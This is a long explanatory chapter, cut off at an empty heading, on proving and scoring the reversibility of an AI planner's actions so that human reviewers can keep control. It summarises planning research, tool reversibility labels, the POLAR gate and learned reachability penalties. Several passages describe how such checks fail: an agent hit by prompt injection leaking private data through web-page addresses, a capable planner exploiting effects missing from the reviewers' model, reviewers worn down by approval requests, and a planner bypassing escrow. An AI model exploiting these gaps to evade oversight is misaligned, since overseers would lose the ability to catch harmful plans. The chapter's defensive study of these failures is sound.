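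A test that covers every state also covers some impossible ones. In a test problem about mixing cocktails, a robot can undo putting a glass down by picking it up again. This fails only if the glass was both in the robot's hand and on the table at the start, because picking it up removes it from the table and the robot cannot restore that impossible state. Daum and colleagues therefore add rules that a program can show to hold in all reachable states, such as that a glass is never in both places. If the program misses a rule, it may report that an action has no universal way back even though the action can always be undone in practice. A reviewer can tolerate this mistake more easily than a report that an action can be undone when it cannot.

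### How the program searches for a way back

An action may be possible in too many states to check each one for a way back. In the problems that Daum and colleagues tested, an average of 174 facts that the action did not touch could still matter to reversing it. Each fact can be true or false, so 174 facts have 2¹⁷⁴ combinations, a 53-digit number.

Their method handles all these states together. For "close valve 7" it works like this:

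1. The program writes down what must hold just after the action: the valve is closed, it is not open, and it has power.
2. It treats every fact that the action did not touch as unknown. To each one it attaches a note of the old value and a mark showing whether the fact has that value now. All the marks start out positive.
3. It passes the problem to a contingent planner, a program whose plans can include observations, such as "check whether pump 3 is running; if it is, do this, and if not, do that".
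4. The goal is that the preconditions are true again and every mark is positive. If a step on the way back switches off a pump that was running, its mark turns negative, and the plan has to switch the pump on again before it ends.

Some actions overwrite a fact without revealing what it was before. If staff can give the command "switch on pump 3" whether or not the pump is already running, the pump runs afterwards in both cases, and nothing in the network shows whether to switch it off again. The program searches separately for a recovery plan for each possible old value, and the action is universally undoable exactly when every search succeeds. The board must make sure that somebody records the old value before the action, because whoever carries out the recovery needs it to choose the right plan.

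Observations matter because the right way back can depend on facts that the action didn't change. To undo switching off an instrument on a satellite, an operator has to switch it on again, which loses its calibration. The operator then has to turn the satellite towards a calibration target, calibrate the instrument, and turn the satellite back to where it was pointing. The plan the program found contains 20 ordinary actions and 6 observations. Each observation assumes that somebody can see the fact in question, and the utility can't see resin inside a valve.

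### From single actions to whole plans

The board has to approve a plan that may contain thousands of actions. Daum and colleagues call a planning task reversible if, from every state the actions can reach, some sequence of them leads back to the start. They prove that a task is reversible exactly when every action in it can be undone.

Suppose first that every action is undoable and that the plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ has led from the start to a new state. The operator undoes *a*ₙ, which restores the state just before it, then undoes *a*ₙ₋₁, and continues until the system is back at the start. Undoing a single action may take many steps.

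Suppose a way back to the start always exists, and someone takes action *a* in state *s*. They can return to the start and repeat the steps that originally led to *s*, which undoes *a*.

The first half of the proof lets a reviewer check the actions instead of the plan. Before the planner proposes anything, the board could have a program examine every command the valve software can give. If all the commands pass, any plan made up of them can be undone in the model, however long or clever it is, and nobody on the board has to understand it.

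If a few commands fail the test, the board can forbid the planner to use them. Undoing a permitted command may require a forbidden one, so the board should either keep the forbidden commands available to its own staff or run the whole test again without them.

### Settling for a state at least as good

A weaker requirement is that we can reach a state in which everything that was true before the action is true again, possibly along with some new facts. Daum and colleagues call an action that meets this requirement rectifiable. Rectifiability extends the "at least invertible" property from single reversing actions to sequences of any length. In a test problem about watching a film, rewinding the tape makes "the film is rewound" true, and no action can make that false again, so rewinding is not undoable. But it is rectifiable, because the only fact it deletes is that the counter stands at zero,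 and pressing the reset button restores that.

In STRIPS, preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, so an extra fact never blocks an action or prevents a goal from being met. A reviewer may well object to an extra fact, though, and the result of the test can depend on how the model is worded. Suppose that publishing the utility's map makes the fact "strangers hold the map" true. Taking the page down restores everything that was true before, and publication passes the test because the extra fact does not count. If the model has the fact "the map is secret" instead, publication fails because it deletes a fact that no action can restore. A board using this test should therefore write down everything it wants to protect as a fact that is true today.

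### How often the test gives an answer

Daum and colleagues tried the at-least-as-good test on 35 domains (families of problems) from planning competitions between 1998 and 2014. They sampled actions from each domain and allowed ten minutes per search.

| Number of domains | Result |
|---|---|
| 9 | A simple check for a single reversing action already settled every action |
| 4 | The new method found longer ways back |
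| 17 | The method proved for many actions that no universal way back exists |
| 4 | The method added little or nothing to the simple check |
| 1 | The problem was too large for the program to read |

When the program found a way back, it usually did so in under a second, although the satellite plans took more than four minutes each. It also proved that no universal way back exists from any of the pushes it examined in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse worker can push boxes but not pull them. Almost all proofs of this kind took little computation, because the problem had no solution even in a simplified version where actions never delete facts. When the simplified version didn't settle the question, the program mostly ran out of time or memory, and a reviewer would have to treat those actions as unproven.

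Many actions can be undone only in some states. Daum and colleagues think a test for finding those states would arguably be the most useful tool in practice, but their version was too slow for most problems. The partial plans it found typically covered half of the cases.

### Thirty-five operations in Amazon's cloud

The puzzles above have fixed rules, so their action models are not in doubt. *Supporting Undoability in System Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) applies the idea to a working system by modelling 35 operations that Amazon offers to customers who rent its computers, such as starting a virtual machine, attaching a disk or reserving an internet address. Customers can change these resources only through Amazon's operations, so a modeller can list every type of action they can take, which nobody could do for a city's pipes.

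Even here, operations that look like opposites often aren't. Starting a virtual machine does not fully undo stopping it, because the machine may come back with a different internet address. The customer also cannot restore identification numbers or creation times. A checker that tested every property would reject a lot of routine work, so an administrator first lists the properties that must be restorable. Somebody changing the size of a group of web servers can safely ignore their creation times, but an auditor who wants to know which machine existed on the night of a theft needs them.

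Weber and colleagues left a few properties out of the model before checking it, and replaced real deletion with "pseudo-delete", which delays the deletion until a later command. They also removed unrecoverable errors. In their original description, an attempt to delete a disk can either succeed or cause a failure that nothing can repair, and an operation that can cause such a failure could never pass the check. With these changes, the tool checked all 35 operations by solving 1,330 planning problems in 11 seconds. Weber and colleagues describe a positive result as "a formal guarantee that any sequence of calls to such operations can be undone". The guarantee holds for the modified model, but that model leaves out some of the failures that an administrator would most want to know about.

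They suggest running the checker either offline or online. An offline check covers every situation in advance, including some that will never occur, so it may reject operations that would have been fine. An online check covers only the current situation, just before the operation runs. This is more precise, but determining the current state takes time. A reviewer who approves a long plan at the outset needs the offline check, since nobody yet knows the state in which the later steps will run.

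The tool also had a logical gap, which Daum and colleagues later closed. To save time, it considered only the facts involved in the most obvious reversing actions and treated all others as false. Suppose staff can reopen a valve only after draining its chamber, which also empties a reserve tank that nobody can refill. The action "open the valve" does not involve the tank, so the tool would treat the tank as already empty. It would then report that staff can undo closing the valve, even though reopening it would empty the tank.

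In the cloud model, this shortcut happened to do no harm. Once Weber and colleagues had added some unstated preconditions by hand, the tool correctly found that all 35 operations were undoable except creating an autoscaling group, a set of machines that grows and shrinks with demand. Without those preconditions, it wrongly rejected several operations. The newer method classified every operation correctly with or without them, in about 16 seconds, and showed that the one exception is still rectifiable. Both programs could examine only the written model, so "correctly" here means according to that model.

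### Actions with more than one outcome

The theory so far assumes that each action has only one possible result. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extends it to actions with several possible results. The paper introduced the distinction between weak reversibility, where undoing an action depends on luck, and strong reversibility, where undoing it is certain to succeed in the end.

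In one of their examples, an action airs a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window may break it, and a broken window cannot be repaired, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. Suppose instead that the window cannot break if the door is already shut. Someone who closes the door first, trying again if it doesn't catch, and then closes the window will certainly get back to a room with both closed, because this order keeps the window from breaking.

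Undoing an action can require a record of how things stood before it. For example, a person can undo a coin toss by tossing again until the original side comes up, but only if they know which side that was. No rule based only on what the coin shows now can restore both heads and tails. Med and colleagues turn this into a quick check. If an action changes something that its preconditions do not mention, no single recovery policy can guarantee to undo it in every state. "Set valve 7 to 60 percent" fails this check because it doesn't specify the valve's earlier setting, and a valve that stood at 40 percent ends up the same as one that stood at 75. A reviewer can spot the problem by comparing the list of what an action changes with the list of its preconditions, and can often deal with it by having someone write down the old setting.

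Strong reversibility usually rests on the assumption, called fairness, that repeated attempts will eventually produce every possible outcome. This may be reasonable for a coin toss, but it describes people poorly. Suppose the utility wants to end its resin contract, and the model contains the action "ask the supplier to annul the contract", with the outcomes "agrees" and "refuses". Under fairness, the board only has to keep asking, so the contract counts as strongly reversible, even though a real supplier who has refused nine times will probably refuse again.

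The budgets that Canonaco and colleagues add to this theory make the problem visible. In the shopping example, getting an order back to the cart costs 3 or 12 if every step goes well. Each time the item sells out before it reaches the cart, the agent has to search and add again, at a further cost of 2. After *n* failures the recovery has cost:

*3 + 2n before shipping, or 12 + 2n after shipping*

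Since *n* has no limit, neither does the worst case.

The customer could get a finite bound by accepting a less demanding end state. If having no order and no item is enough, the worst case costs 10, because cancelling costs 1, returning costs 10, and neither can fail in this model. Whether a guarantee exists depends on which end state is accepted. Similarly, the board might find that it can always afford clean water from some source, even if it cannot guarantee clean water from the old mains.

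Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from 20 domains and measured each recovery by its number of steps. They searched only for recoveries that involve only the variables in an action's preconditions, so a shorter or safer way back may exist that involves other variables.

| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Recovery certain, with a finite maximum cost | 383 |
| Recovery certain only through unlimited retries | 506 |
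| Recovery possible with luck, no certain one found | 11 |
| Irreversible | 158 |
| No answer | 813 |

Almost all the actions in the second row, 504 of them, come from a version of the aeroplane problem with uncertain outcomes. With luck, their effects can be undone at a cost of at most 9, but the recoveries the program found have no upper limit on cost. A reviewer told only that these actions were "reversible" would not have known this. Because many cases went unanswered, a board that approved only actions proven reversible would also have to refuse many harmless ones.

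The comparison with the earlier study showed that the software Med and colleagues used had wrongly discarded outcomes in which an action changes nothing. These outcomes matter because an attempt that achieves nothing has to be repeated, which can mean there is no limit on the number of actions a recovery takes.

### Finding a way back and checking one

For actions with a single outcome, deciding whether a way back exists from a given set of states is PSPACE-complete in general, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has any solution. All known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the description. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) shows that weak reversibility is equally hard. Strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, so every method takes exponential time in the worst case. If one policy has to work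 from every starting state, the exact difficulty is unknown, but it lies between EXPTIME and NEXPTIME, a class at least as hard.

Checking a proposed way back can be much easier than finding one. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* relies on the fact that if one fixed sequence undoes an action in every state, that sequence can involve only the facts in the action's preconditions. A program can therefore check a proposed sequence for every state with a single simulation. It starts with those facts, applies the action and then the sequence, and confirms that each step is possible and mentions no other facts, and that the sequence restores the starting facts.

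The planner can do the hard search and hand over a sequence, which a short program that the utility's engineers understand can check by simulation. A wrong sequence fails the simulation, so the reviewer can benefit from the planner's ability without trusting the planner.

Plans that contain observations are harder to check. Daum and colleagues note that checking them is itself a difficult problem, and one of the planning programs they tried sometimes produced invalid undo plans because of a bug. The board would want to know which program produced its proof and whether anyone had checked the result independently.

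### What the description leaves out

All these proofs assume that the action model is complete. The STRIPS formula leaves every fact unchanged unless the action adds or deletes it, so if the model omits an effect, whatever that effect changes stays the same in the proof. The return flight from Turin is a harmless example. It restores every fact in the model, but the model doesn't include money or time, so the proof leaves out the price of the fuel and the lost day.

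A model of the resin could consist of two actions:

- "Dose the main" requires and deletes "the main is free of resin", and adds "there is resin in the main".
- "Flush the main" requires and deletes "there is resin in the main", and adds "the main is free of resin".

Given the rule that these two facts are never true together, a program can immediately prove that dosing can be undone. The proof is valid, but its conclusion becomes false when the resin hardens after two days.

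An engineer could repair the model by allowing flushing only while the resin is soft, and by adding "the resin hardens" as an action that happens by itself. Dosing would still pass, because the test checks for a way back directly after the action, when the resin is soft. But hardening would fail, since nothing can soften the resin again, and the board could no longer conclude that every plan is reversible. A model therefore has to include what happens by itself as well as what people and machines do.

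That omission is easy to fix once somebody has thought of it. Omissions nobody has thought of are more likely to matter when the planner is more capable than the reviewers. Suppose the new software reduces leakage by opening and closing valves in a rhythm that shakes rust loose and drives it into the cracks. Every valve movement can be proved reversible, and after 4,000 movements the staff can still return each valve to its old position, but by then some of the rust has come out of people's taps. No engineer listed "loosens rust" as an effect of moving a valve, because a single movement loosens hardly any.

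If the planner's plan works better than anything the engineers could have devised, it may be using something about the pipes that they did not know and so could not have put in the model. This can happen without the planner intending to deceive anyone. The theorem about whole plans does not guarantee that such a plan can be reversed, because it covers any sequence of actions only if each action has exactly the effects given in its description.

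The board can test the description by carrying out each action in one district, measuring as much as possible, and looking for changes that the description does not predict. Any such change proves the description wrong, but finding none does not prove it complete. The engineers may have measured the wrong things or stopped too early, and moving a valve 20 times may not have the same effects as moving it 4,000 times.

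Omissions can also make a model too pessimistic. If it leaves out a remedy, such as renting a machine that scrapes pipes clean, the program may report that no way back exists when one does. The board should check whether the list of remedies is complete before relying on a "no", and whether the list of effects is complete before relying on a "yes". Checking the effects is much harder, because the utility decides which remedies it buys but has no control over what resin does in an iron pipe.

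People are most likely to list the effects of actions correctly for designed systems with a fixed set of commands. Even the cloud model covered only what Amazon's operations act on, such as whether a machine is running, how large it is and which disks are attached to it. Weber and colleagues left the internal state of these resources for future work. For the utility, the best candidates for a proof are the valve controllers in step A. The proof could show that staff can return every controller to its earlier settings from any combination of settings that the software's commands can produce. The engineers would still have to find out what those combinations do to the pipes.

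## Scoring actions by how reversible they are

A proof of reversibility gives only a yes or a no, and the planning programs often ran out of time before reaching either. Most actions an AI agent can take also lack the complete action model that a proof needs. Researchers have therefore tried grading each action by how easily someone could undo it. A person can assign the grade in advance, a program can derive it from a list of which actions undo which, or an agent can learn it by acting and then trying to return to where it started.

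### Labels written in advance

Waghmare and Sufi sort the tools that AI agents use into five classes, and suggest how freely an agent should be allowed to use each class:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
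| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without approval |

A tool gets the class of its worst effect, and an unknown tool gets R4. Some tools get a lower class when the agent uses them in a narrowly defined safe way. For example, a database command that starts with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but Waghmare and Sufi do not accept that word alone as proof that the command is safe, because it may call a function that does more than read.

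With labels like these, a reviewer can look up how reversible each step of a plan is without predicting anything. Each label is based on a prediction by the person who wrote it, so the reviewer needs to know how accurate the labels are.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels with AI assistance for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They put 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4, and only 88 in the three classes between.

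They compared these labels with hints that the tools' makers supply, such as "read-only" or "destructive". They matched hints to 481 of the tools and translated the hints into classes by a fixed rule. The labels and translated hints differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The hints gave the stricter class for 85 of these and the laxer class for 33. Ten tools labeled irreversible in the registry had hints that translate to "no effect". The hints cannot express compensation, so they could never produce R2. The comparison doesn't show which was right, since the registry's labels are drafts too.

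A human review gave even less agreement. Sufi, one of the two authors, rated 148 tools, and 75 of the ratings matched the registry. Sufi rated 67 tools as harder to reverse than the registry had, and six as easier. The review was not an independent check, because an AI system proposed the ratings for 139 of the tools and Sufi approved them in batches. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but relatively few R0 tools, so the match rate is weak evidence about the registry as a whole.

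The R1 tools are the most relevant part of the review for exact restoration. The registry listed 31, and Sufi agreed about one. Many of the disagreements came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could restore the old state. The answers depend on where an organization uses the tool and what access it has given the agent, so a single label for the tool cannot cover every case.

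### Trying the labels on recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also examined 2,158 recordings of agents working on test tasks and counted the points where different rules would have paused the agent for approval. All the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 runs, testers had planted an attacker's instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and the analysts could tie it to a particular action in 29 of the 47.

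| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web pages treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard is a program that records what the agent has done. Once the agent has read some data, the guard raises to R4 any later action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The guard catches 11 more attack actions than asking before every write does, but only if it treats fetching a web page as a way to send data out. The address that the agent requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

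So the classes added little here, and the gain came from one sensible decision about the web. The replay also cannot show what a person would have answered or what the agent would have done next. Either rule would have required many approvals. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, the guard would have interrupted 651 at least once, and people who get that many requests may well start approving them without reading.

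### Deriving a score from a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, make the reasons behind a score visible. Their program checks an AI agent's actions just before they run. A person whom they call the curator first writes down how each tool that changes something could be undone, using five relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another action exactly undoes this one | *w* |
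| Bounded reversibility | The action can be undone while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another action makes up for this one, at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible consumption | The action uses up something nobody can replace | 0 |
| External side effect | The action sends something outside, such as an email | 0 |

The weight *w* expresses the curator's confidence in the entry on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is a fraction that represents a cancellation fee or similar cost.

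When the agent proposes an action, the program does the following:

1. It reads the current state from the database and the record of executed actions, without relying on the agent's own account.
2. It goes through the proposed actions from last to first and looks up an entry that would undo each one. If the entry has a condition, the program checks it against the current state.
3. It joins these entries into an inverse sequence and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step.
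4. It refuses the action if it finds no complete sequence, or if the score is below 0.80.

In symbols, for an inverse sequence π made up of steps *u*:

*score(π) = min score(u), over all u in π*

A language model can draft new entries, but they take effect only after a person approves them. When the program blocks an action, a reviewer can see which entry was responsible and dispute it.

Kang and colleagues describe the inverse sequence as a hypothesis about recovery. The version they tested neither worked out the full state the action would produce nor tried the inverse sequence. A high score therefore means only that someone has written down a plausible way to undo the action.

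### The water plan's score

With invented weights, the utility's four steps would score as follows:

| Step | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: valve software | Inverse: reinstall the old version | 0.95 |
| B: resin contract | Compensation: pay a termination fee | 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63 |
| C: resin in the mains | Irreversible consumption of clean pipe | 0 |
| D: network map | External side effect | 0 |

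The weakest step scores 0, so the program rejects the plan, as the board already suspected it should. The board can also use the table to see what it could change. If the planner drops C and D, the remaining plan scores 0.63 and still fails because of the contract. If the utility also negotiates a lower termination fee, reducing the loss from 0.3 to 0.1, the contract scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and A and B pass together.

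The score depends heavily on which relation the curator picks. A curator could reasonably enter step C as bounded reversibility with a weight of 0.9, on the condition that there is no hardened resin in the pipes. Step C would then score 0.9 instead of 0, because the program, like the test on the action model, checks the condition before the resin has hardened. Kang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the program can wrongly approve an action if the curator leaves out an irreversible effect and enters some way of undoing the action.

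The weakest-step rule also ignores how many weak steps there are. A plan of ten steps that each score 0.81 scores 0.81 as a whole. If the scores were independent probabilities that each step could be recovered from, the chance of recovering from all ten would be 0.81¹⁰, or about 12 percent. The curator's weights are not probabilities, so the board should not use this figure either, but it shows why a long plan should be judged more cautiously than its weakest step suggests. Kang and colleagues add up the losses along a sequence, but the program uses the total only to choose among sequences that have already passed.

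### Testing the gate on customer service tasks

Kang and colleagues tested the program on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They used six language models as agents and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and business, with and without the program. They measured task reward, which reflects how well the agent handled the customer's request.

The average reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. At the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. In telecoms, it rose for three models. At the shop, it fell for five of the six models, including gpt-oss-120B, whose average dropped from 0.455 to 0.213.

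The likely reason is that, at the shop, the program mostly blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods and cancellations of pending orders, because the curator had entered these as external side effects. Customers often have good reason to ask for them. Returning goods also undoes a purchase, so the program was stopping people from reversing earlier actions because the reversal could not itself be reversed. The board could make the same mistake with the resin contract. Terminating it is hard to take back, so a strict gate would block the termination just when the board wanted to get out. Recovery actions therefore need a separate rule, since someone returning to an accepted state does not usually need a way back to the bad one.

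Another test casts doubt on whether searching for an inverse helped. For one model at the airline, Kang and colleagues switched off every relation except exact inverses. The curator had found no exact inverses there, so the program refused almost every action that would have changed anything. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full program in the same set of tests. The uncertainty ranges overlap and each version had its own comparison runs, so refusing almost everything was not necessarily better. But these results give no reason to think that the derived scores improved on it.

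Task reward also doesn't measure safety. Nobody checked which of the 1,745 blocked actions would have done harm. A reviewer might accept a lower reward in exchange for fewer permanent mistakes, but the experiment does not show whether there were fewer.

### Learning to get back

Learned scores are older than either of these systems. They come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) wanted robots to practise without a person putting everything back after each attempt. They trained two policies, or ways of choosing actions: a forward policy for doing the task and a reset policy for returning to the starting situation.

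Training the reset policy also produces an estimate, *Q*, of how well it will do after a given action. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 for a failed one, *Q* is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed. Before the forward policy takes an action, the program compares the estimate with a minimum:

*allow action a in state s only if Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min*

If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over. In a small grid world, raising the minimum acceptable estimate from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 percent without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. With a simulated runner near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and ended with a much higher reward.

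The estimate is useful to the reviewer because it concerns a way of getting back that the agent has actually practised. But the ability belongs to the agent, so a high *Q* does not give the board its own way to recover. The board would have to rely on the agent's cooperation just when it had lost confidence in the agent's plan.

Eysenbach and colleagues also treat all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues worked on how to account for such differences in severity.

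### Counting what an action puts out of reach

Krakovna and colleagues start with the reachability of one state from another. Let *N* be the number of steps an agent needs to get from state *x* to state *y*, and let γ be a discount between 0 and 1 that makes slow routes count for less. Then:

*R(x; y) = the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve*

If γ is 1, *R* is the best chance of ever getting from *x* to *y*. An agent could measure irreversibility as 1 − *R*, with *R* calculated from the current state to the baseline. But this measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the baseline cannot be reached, so it gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

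Relative reachability instead looks at every state and asks how much harder it has become to reach. With *s* as the current state, *s*′ as the baseline and *S* as the set of all states:

*d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × the sum over all x in S of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)*

The agent subtracts this penalty, multiplied by a chosen factor, from its reward. Suppose a model of the utility tracks only two facts, whether the mains contain hardened resin and whether strangers hold the map, which gives four possible states. Before the plan starts, the board can still bring about any of them. After the resin hardens, it can reach only the two states with resin, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Publishing the map alone also gives a penalty of 0.5. Doing both leaves only one reachable state, so the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75. In all three cases, the simpler measure gives 1 and the weakest-step rule gives 0.

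The penalty does not depend on how much the lost states matter to people. In the example, resin in the drinking water and a published map get the same penalty because each closes off two states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, but then someone has to choose the weights or an agent has to learn them from human feedback.

In one grid world, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. The agent can push the box back in the second case, but it then ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting position. The simple measure therefore gave both routes the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter one and trapped the box. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

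The choice of baseline still matters, and Krakovna and colleagues got their most reliable results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. They note that this has an odd consequence. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so this baseline doesn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car.

The exact measure also requires calculating the reachability between every pair of states. A network of 300 valves, each open or closed, already has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. Krakovna and colleagues say the calculation is feasible only in simple grid worlds, and they suggest using a set of representative states for anything larger. A reviewer would then have to ask who chose those states, since an action could rule out something important that none of them includes.

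### Learning from the order of events

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that needs neither a model nor labels. The agent learns from recordings which of two situations tends to come first. A whole vase always appears before a broken one, but an open valve appears before a closed one about as often as after it.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, restate the measure, which is called precedence. For two states *s* and *s*′, it is a ratio of expected counts over the agent's runs:

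*ψ(s, s′) = pairs in which s comes after s′ ÷ all pairs of s and s′, in either order*

The method scores an action taken in state *s* by averaging ψ(*s*′, *s*) over the states *s*′ that the action may lead to. A score near 0.5 suggests that the action is reversible, because the two states occur in both orders. A score near 1 suggests that it is irreversible, because *s*′ never leads back to *s*.

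A score based on the order of events reflects what people or agents chose to do as well as what they could have done. Suppose a water utility has never removed a meter after installing it, although a fitter could do so in ten minutes. Installing a meter would score near 1, meaning almost irreversible. A burst pipe would score much lower, because the utility's records show burst pipes becoming whole again after repairs. Each repair would count as a return to the earlier state, and the flooded cellars would not affect the score.

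Sorstkins and colleagues make the general criticism that the classifier learns only from the agent's own runs and may overfit to its habits, so that it mislabels actions in both directions. It also looks at pairs of events within a fixed window of time, which can hide a slow way back. They propose counting actual returns instead. After each action, their program waits up to *K* steps to see whether the agent comes back to the state it left. It records *y* = 1 if so and *y* = 0 if not, and updates its estimate Φ a little each time:

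*new Φ = (1 − α) × old Φ + α × y*

The agent gets less reward when Φ is low. If an action looks much worse than expected, the program also puts the agent back where it was. This method reduced falls by more than 99.8 percent in a game about walking along a cliff, and reduced illegal actions by at least 99.9 percent in a game about driving a taxi.

These figures are less useful to a reviewer than they look. Sorstkins and colleagues found that the critical component was putting the agent back, which the simulation allows at any time. The experiment therefore has a built-in way to reverse actions, which is what the board wants to verify in a plan. Φ also measures how often the agent actually returned, so an agent that walks steadily towards its goal gets low scores for steps it could easily have retraced.

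Another follow-up, *When to Ask for Help* (2022), trains a classifier to detect whether the agent's current state is already irreversible. A supervisor can use this to decide when to step in, but it comes too late to help decide whether to approve the action.

### Why learned scores are weakest on new plans

All these estimates summarise what happened after earlier actions. A trained network will also produce a number for a situation that was not in its training data, by treating it like the situations it was trained on, with no indication that the number is a guess.

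Suppose the utility trains a scorer on ten years of its own records. These contain many thousands of valve movements and regular doses of chlorine, which disappears from the water within days. The scorer may match the sealing resin most closely to chlorine, since staff add both to the mains in small amounts, and so rate the resin as easy to reverse. But the resin hardens, and the records contain no example of anything that does.

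Because their estimates may be poor for states the agent has not seen, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a group of networks, usually 20, each with a different random starting point. When the networks' scores differ, the program can act cautiously, for example by stopping the agent if any score is low. In the puck task, an agent using only one network failed to learn and still needed many manual resets, so the group clearly helped. But comparing scores reveals only some gaps in experience, since twenty networks trained on the same chlorine records could all make the same mistake about the resin.

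According to Eysenbach and colleagues, the agent also cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a city has no manual reset for its water mains, and nobody wants to collect training examples of the worst irreversible mistakes.

Relative reachability has a less obvious version of the same problem. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues counted a state as reachable only if the agent could get to it through moves it had already made. A state the agent had never seen therefore counted as unreachable both before and after an action, so cutting off access to it added nothing to the penalty.

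A planner more capable than the reviewer is most useful when it proposes something people have not tried, but those are also the cases where a learned score is based on the least experience. The board can check whether the records contain the action under similar conditions without forecasting anything. If they don't, the board should treat the step as unscored.

### Why reversible steps may not make a reversible plan

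Even if every step is scored correctly, the board must also judge the whole plan. Zhai and colleagues describe a task by its reversibility ratio, the share of the available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. If eight out of ten tools qualify, the ratio is 0.8, and they conclude that at least a fifth of the actions in a typical run will cause a loss that nobody can avoid when plans change. This follows only if the agent uses all its tools equally often. The ratio doesn't account for how often each tool is used, so it is the same whether an agent calls an irreversible tool all day or never.

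The weakest-step rule does look at the actions in the plan, but it can fail when one step removes the means of undoing another. Consider two invented steps:

1. The utility replaces its old valve controllers and puts them in a storeroom. It can undo this by refitting them, so the step scores 0.95.
2. The utility sells the contents of the storeroom for scrap. It can buy similar equipment at a small loss, so the step scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.855.

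The plan scores 0.855 and passes the threshold of 0.80. But if the manufacturer no longer makes the old controllers, the utility cannot undo the first step after taking the second. Each score was reasonable for its own step. The money covers the value of the scrapped equipment, but it does not replace the old controllers needed to undo the first step.

As a partial safeguard, POLAR refuses when two entries contain incompatible claims about the same fact. This would catch the problem only if the curator had recorded the stored controllers as a fact involved in both steps.

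Undoing one step can also use up the money or time needed to undo another. If the board has 5 million euros for reversals and each of two steps costs 3 million to undo, it can undo only one. Steps can also combine to do something that neither does alone, as when an agent reads a private file and then fetches a web page whose address contains what it read. The session guard catches this because it takes earlier steps into account, unlike a fixed label for each tool.

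An earlier step can also make a later one easier to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi let an organization lower the class of a private file edit if it first confirms that a saved copy exists. A reviewer who added up standard labels would miss this too and reject a safe plan.

Chaining works when every undo is exact and the staff work backwards from the last step, as in the theorem Daum and colleagues proved about whole plans. If step 2 removed something needed to undo step 1, the exact undo of step 2 restores it before step 1 is undone. Compensation doesn't guarantee this because it leads to a different state, from which the next recovery may not work.

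In practice, "exactly" has to cover everything that the remaining recoveries use, including spare parts, passwords and trained staff. Nobody else may have changed those things in the meantime. The costs and times of all the recoveries together, from *r₁* for the first step to *rₙ* for the last, must also stay within the board's limits:

*cost(r₁) + … + cost(rₙ) ≤ k and time(r₁) + … + time(rₙ) ≤ T*

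When some steps allow only compensation, the board can still combine them safely if no step or remedy uses up, changes or blocks anything that another step's remedy needs. Its engineers can list what each remedy needs and compare that with what every other step does, which takes 12 comparisons for four steps. They might find that flushing soft resin out of the mains takes a strong flow of water, while the new valve software keeps the flow low to reduce leakage. The staff would then need to have a way to override the software before the first dose goes in. The comparison covers only the needs the engineers have listed, so they should also try each remedy in one district with the other reversible steps already in place.

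## Escrow: holding actions before they take effect

Escrow postpones an action's effect, whereas snapshots, proofs and scores all concern what someone can do after the action has taken effect. Once a reviewer approves the action, it waits in a store, such as a program's queue or a lawyer's safe, until someone releases or cancels it or a deadline passes.

While the action is on hold, the board can cancel it without knowing what it would have led to. But the board must ensure that the planner can't release the action on its own or get the same result another way.

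### If nobody answers before the deadline

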